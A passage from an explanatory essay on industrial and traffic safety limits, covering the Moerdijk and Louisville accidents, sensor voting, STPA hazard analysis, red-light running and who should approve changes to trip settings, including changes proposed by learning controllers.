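A temperature limit protects only the places where sensors measure the temperature, and the Moerdijk reactor had too few sensors to detect the hot spots where the reaction started.

A safety rule can also do harm when the sensors it relies on break. John Thomas, a systems engineer, describes a Learjet whose tyre burst and damaged the sensors that confirm the wheels are on the ground. Reverse thrust helps an aircraft stop on a runway but is dangerous in flight, so the software blocked it unless all those sensors were working. The computer then increased the thrust. Four people died, although the computer had behaved as its designers intended.

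The usual remedy is to fit several sensors and let them vote. Suppose each sensor on the invented reactor has a 1 percent chance of missing a real overheating, and gives a false high reading once in ten years that takes a day to repair. (These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the sensors as independent.)

| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real overheating | Needless trips |
|---|---|---|
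| One sensor | 1% | One in 10 years |
| Two, either can trip | 0.01% | One in 5 years |
| Two, both must agree | 2% | One in about 18,000 years |
| Three, any two must agree | 0.03% | One in about 6,000 years |

Adding a second sensor reduces either missed trips or needless trips but increases the other, depending on how engineers connect it. Three sensors reduce both, so plants often use three where a needless trip is expensive.

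### Needless trips and restarts

A needless trip creates risk as well as lost production, because shutting down and restarting take a plant through conditions that are rare in normal running. In August 2017, after a compressor failed at an Esso refinery in the Netherlands, all six furnaces in one unit tripped. According to an account hosted by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, a tube in one of the furnaces split and caught fire about two hours later. The timing alone does not prove that the trip caused the split, but the fire shows that a plant can still be dangerous after a shutdown.

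If a restart has one chance in 10,000 of causing a serious accident, two needless trips a year would cause an average of one such accident every 5,000 years. In the earlier pump-failure example, the reactor's layers of protection kept the rate to one in a million years, so the restarts would cause 200 times as many serious accidents as the failure that the trip guards against. Needless trips also tempt staff to switch the trip off.

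The Moerdijk explosion happened during a restart. The plant's control software was set up for normal running and gave the operators little help. They had not been trained to start up that unit, and they expected alarms and pressure swings. They thought the reactor was heating too slowly, so they added heat. A learning controller trained mostly on steady production would have few examples of restarts and would have to extrapolate when the process was least predictable.

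Marsh's remedies include control systems that work during start-up as well as steady running, and procedures that mark the safety-critical steps and their limits. Plants can also reduce restarts by voting between sensors and keeping the process far enough from the trip point.

### Running close to the limit

If hotter batches finish sooner, an optimiser tends to raise the average temperature as far as the rules allow. Suppose a hypothetical reactor trips at 158°C, and its hourly temperatures are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1°C.

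| Average temperature | Expected trips |
|---|---|
| 153°C | One in about 400 years |
| 154°C | One in about 4 years |
| 155°C | About one a month |

When the temperature is two degrees higher, ordinary variation sets off a trip once a month instead of almost never. These trips happen even though the optimiser never chose a forbidden temperature, and each one is a demand on the safety system, followed by a restart.

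Better control reduces the variation in temperature, as people who sell optimisers reasonably point out, but it doesn't slow the temperature rise after a fault. If the standard deviation falls to 0.5°C, the reactor can average 155.5°C and still trip only once in about 400 years. But if the cooling fails and the temperature rises by 2°C a minute, a reactor at 155.5°C reaches the trip in 75 seconds, compared with four minutes from 150°C. The alarm at 154°C would also sound all the time, so someone would probably raise its setting or turn it off.

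The trip still acts eight degrees before the point of no return, but the operator has lost the chance to act first, so an analyst could no longer count the alarm as a layer of protection. In the earlier example, losing the control system and its alarms made accidents ten times as frequent. The optimiser's upper limit should therefore be below both the alarm and the trip, and should depend on how long an operator needs to respond. Before regulators halved the vertical separation of aircraft, they measured height errors and calculated the new risk, whereas an optimiser can use up a margin before anyone has calculated the risk.

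People also bypass safety measures when no software is involved. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Nancy Leveson lists production pressure among the underlying causes of accidents. Her examples include Bhopal, India, where economic pressures contributed to the decision to turn off protective equipment such as refrigeration before the disaster.

### Two limits that cannot both be met

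At Moerdijk, a vessel downstream of the reactor separated liquid from gas, and the gas went through a line to the flare to be burned. Liquid must not enter a flare, so an automatic trip closed the gas line whenever the liquid level rose too high. This happened during the restart, while the runaway reaction was producing gas. The gas could then escape only through relief devices that were too small for it.

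One rule protected the flare from liquid, and the other protected the reactor from pressure. Each was reasonable by itself, but in this situation no valve position satisfied both. When the level returned to normal, the line stayed closed because the software had no automatic reset and the operator did not reset it by hand.

The same problem can arise at traffic signals when a train or boat approaches. The signals may have to change before a pedestrian has had the full crossing time. The NCUTCD, a committee that advises on the US traffic manual, accepts that this time must sometimes be cut short because the train or boat cannot stop. It also warns that people with limited mobility, hearing or sight are particularly at risk when it is.

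Engineers can decide in advance which limit takes priority, as in the traffic manual. A safety filter needs the same decision, since it has no permitted action when two of its constraints conflict. Sometimes engineers can remove the conflict instead. Reactor 6's relief pipe ran to a catch tank, and a similar tank might let a plant release gas without sending liquid to the flare.

### Leveson's critique

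Leveson points out that no protective device failed at Moerdijk. The level trip and the relief valves all worked as designed until the vessels burst. Traditional methods are used to find parts that fail or readings that deviate, so they are poorly suited to accidents in which every part works as designed but the combination is dangerous.

Slides from the Flight Test Safety Committee (2019) give a harmless example. Some rental cars disabled themselves if they moved while the engine was off. A ferry's motion triggered this rule, so nobody could drive the cars off at the port. Testing the car alone would not have revealed the problem.

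Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when the people, software and equipment controlling a process do not keep it within its safety constraints. They may rely on a wrong model of the process, as the Moerdijk operators did when they believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Leveson argues that a list of limits for separate components is not enough, but does not reject limits, and gives a maximum reactor pressure as one example of a safety constraint.

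Leveson's method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. The analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of everyone and everything that controls the process, including managers and regulators. They then ask when each control action would be unsafe, and work out what could cause it to happen. For the valve in the Moerdijk gas line, the third step might look like this:

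| Action: close the gas line | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Not done | Liquid is about to enter the flare |
| Done | The reactor is producing gas that has to escape |
| Done too late | Liquid has already entered the flare |
| Kept up too long | The level is normal again, but gas is building up |

The second and fourth rows describe what happened. A HAZOP team might also have found them, but only by connecting a high level in one vessel with high pressure in another.

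In the comparison that Leveson considers the most scientific, two expert teams analysed the same unit of a fertiliser plant. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a flaw in the shutdown logic that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team, which knew nothing about the fire, found the flaw with less than half the people and in less than half the time.

That result is encouraging, but the choice of plant favoured STPA. The HAZOP was done before the plant started up, and the researchers chose a plant where it had already missed something. A fair test would also include flaws that STPA had missed and HAZOP had caught. Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, also took part in the comparison. Leveson says that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

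STPA also depends on what its users know. Analysts applying it to Louisville could have asked what happens if the vent stays shut during heating, but only a laboratory test could have shown how violently the sugar would react. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026) suggests designing systems with fewer interactions, because simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, though somewhat less efficiently.

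For a plant with a learning controller, the diagram would include the learner, the safety filter, the operators and whoever retrains the software. The analysts could then ask when an action the filter permits would be dangerous, for example because an operator is adjusting the same valve by hand. Operators already supervise automation and can misunderstand what it is doing, and Leveson expects AI to make this problem worse.

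### Drivers who ignore the signal

The formulas for yellow and all-red times assume that drivers try to obey the signal. A 1.4-second all-red gives no protection against a car that enters five seconds into the red. Crashes involving red-light running killed 1,086 people in the United States in 2023, according to Hu's *Red light running*. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) cite a study of fatal crashes at signalled junctions in 1999 and 2000, in which the drivers of 20 percent of the vehicles involved had disobeyed the signal. The causes included alcohol, speeding and racing, which no clearance time can correct for.

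Red-light cameras reduce red-light running more than a long enough yellow does, according to IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras*. Hu cites a study in which cameras cut the rate of fatal red-light crashes in large cities by 21 percent. Cameras also cause some rear-end crashes, because more drivers stop suddenly.

Engineers can protect other drivers from red-light running as well as discourage it. Zinn's *Red Light Protection using DARE* describes a commercial controller that lengthens the all-red interval when it predicts that a driver will run the light. FHWA advises engineers to consider whether a junction needs signals at all, since replacing them eliminates red-light running there.

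In Doha, engineers used measurements of drivers' behaviour to make the settings safer. Nader Nezhad and Mohammed (2026), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Improve Signalised Junction Safety Using SCATS Variations*, studied the city's network of more than 450 adaptive signals using signal logs, crash and violation records, and video from some junctions. At night and in other quiet periods, a disproportionate share of red-light entries and conflicts involved the phase in which both directions of a street go straight ahead together, which the standard table of conflicts permits.

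The engineers programmed the signals to skip this phase when traffic was light and give each direction its own green. On critical approaches they also lengthened the all-red interval by three to four seconds. Of the 133 junctions in the programme, 98 skip phases only in quiet periods, typically from 11 pm to 5 am on weekdays. Another 19 skip one or more risky phases permanently, and the other 16 were unsuitable.

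| During the quiet periods | Change at treated junctions |
|---|---|
| Entries on red per 1,000 signal cycles | Down about 18% |
| Near misses per 10,000 vehicles | Down about 15–20% |
| Severe near misses | Down more than 25% |
| Average delay | Up 3–5% |

Red-light entries stayed about the same at comparison junctions, so a general improvement in driving is an unlikely explanation. The engineers changed the phases and the all-red time together, so the results do not show how much each contributed. They also counted near misses instead of crashes, and had not yet studied the effects on pedestrians and cyclists. The gains may not last. When Minnesota lengthened its all-red times, the drop in crashes that followed lasted only about a year.

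Rewarding a controller only for reducing delay would not have favoured either change. Engineers used the data to find weaknesses in the existing settings and decided how much delay to accept in return for correcting them.

### Who may change a limit?

The Louisville plant had a written management of change policy from 2006, which required changes to be reviewed before they took effect, but often did not follow it. When the company enlarged Reactor 3's relief valve, the review called for an update to the HAZOP, which nobody completed. The company did not review the same change to Reactor 4. By 2021, the plant was also making Product 034 in Reactor 2, which had the small valve, and had not reviewed that change either. The review for Reactors 5 and 6 identified the need for a hazard analysis, but the plant decided against one because the design copied Reactor 2.

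No single employee was responsible for making the policy work. The CSB recommends that each of the company's caramel plants give that job to a named person who understands process safety.

Suppose someone proposes raising the invented reactor's trip from 158°C to 160°C. A learner's report that hotter batches make more product explains why the plant would like the change, but gives no reason to think it is safe. A thousand good batches at 155°C would not help much either. The setting came from the point of no return, minus 6°C for a three-minute delay and 2°C for sensor error. If new valves cut the delay to two minutes, the sum becomes

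166 − 4 − 2 = 160°C,

and tests of the valves would be suitable evidence. The change might then go through these steps:

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Suggest that the setting could change | Operators, engineers or a learned model |
| Test the valves and repeat the calculation | Process and safety engineers |
| Check for effects on other limits and equipment | A review team that includes an operator |
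| Approve the new value | A manager with written authority |
| Enter the value and test the trip | An authorised technician |
| Update the procedures, training and hazard analysis | The person responsible for the policy |

A learned model can supply evidence at the first two steps. It could estimate from each batch how much deposits have reduced the cooling, and this drifting limit is the best case for learning. Software might lower the trip setting automatically within an approved range, although too low a setting would cause needless trips. Raising the setting should require a person's approval, because raising it by mistake removes protection.

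Learned models could also detect faults. The CSB used temperature and pressure readings from the scrubber, which cleaned the vented gas, to help determine when Reactor 6's vent valve had closed. Until then, the readings had been similar to those from earlier batches of the product. A model trained on those batches might have raised an alarm within minutes, without data from explosions. It would not have shown that a closed vent was dangerous, so engineers would still have had to decide what the alarm should do.

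Leveson proposes writing down the assumptions behind a safety design and watching for signs that they no longer hold. One assumption at Moerdijk was that the catalyst had the same composition as in 1977, and one at Louisville was that only Reactors 3 and 4 made Product 034. Staff can use such a list to see which changes need a review, even those that look like routine purchasing or scheduling.

Retraining a learning controller can also invalidate an assumption, for example by moving the process to a temperature or feed rate that the hazard analysis did not consider. Reviewing every weekly update in full would be impractical, so a plant could approve a range of operating conditions in advance, let the learner change its policy within that range, and require a new review before anyone widens it.
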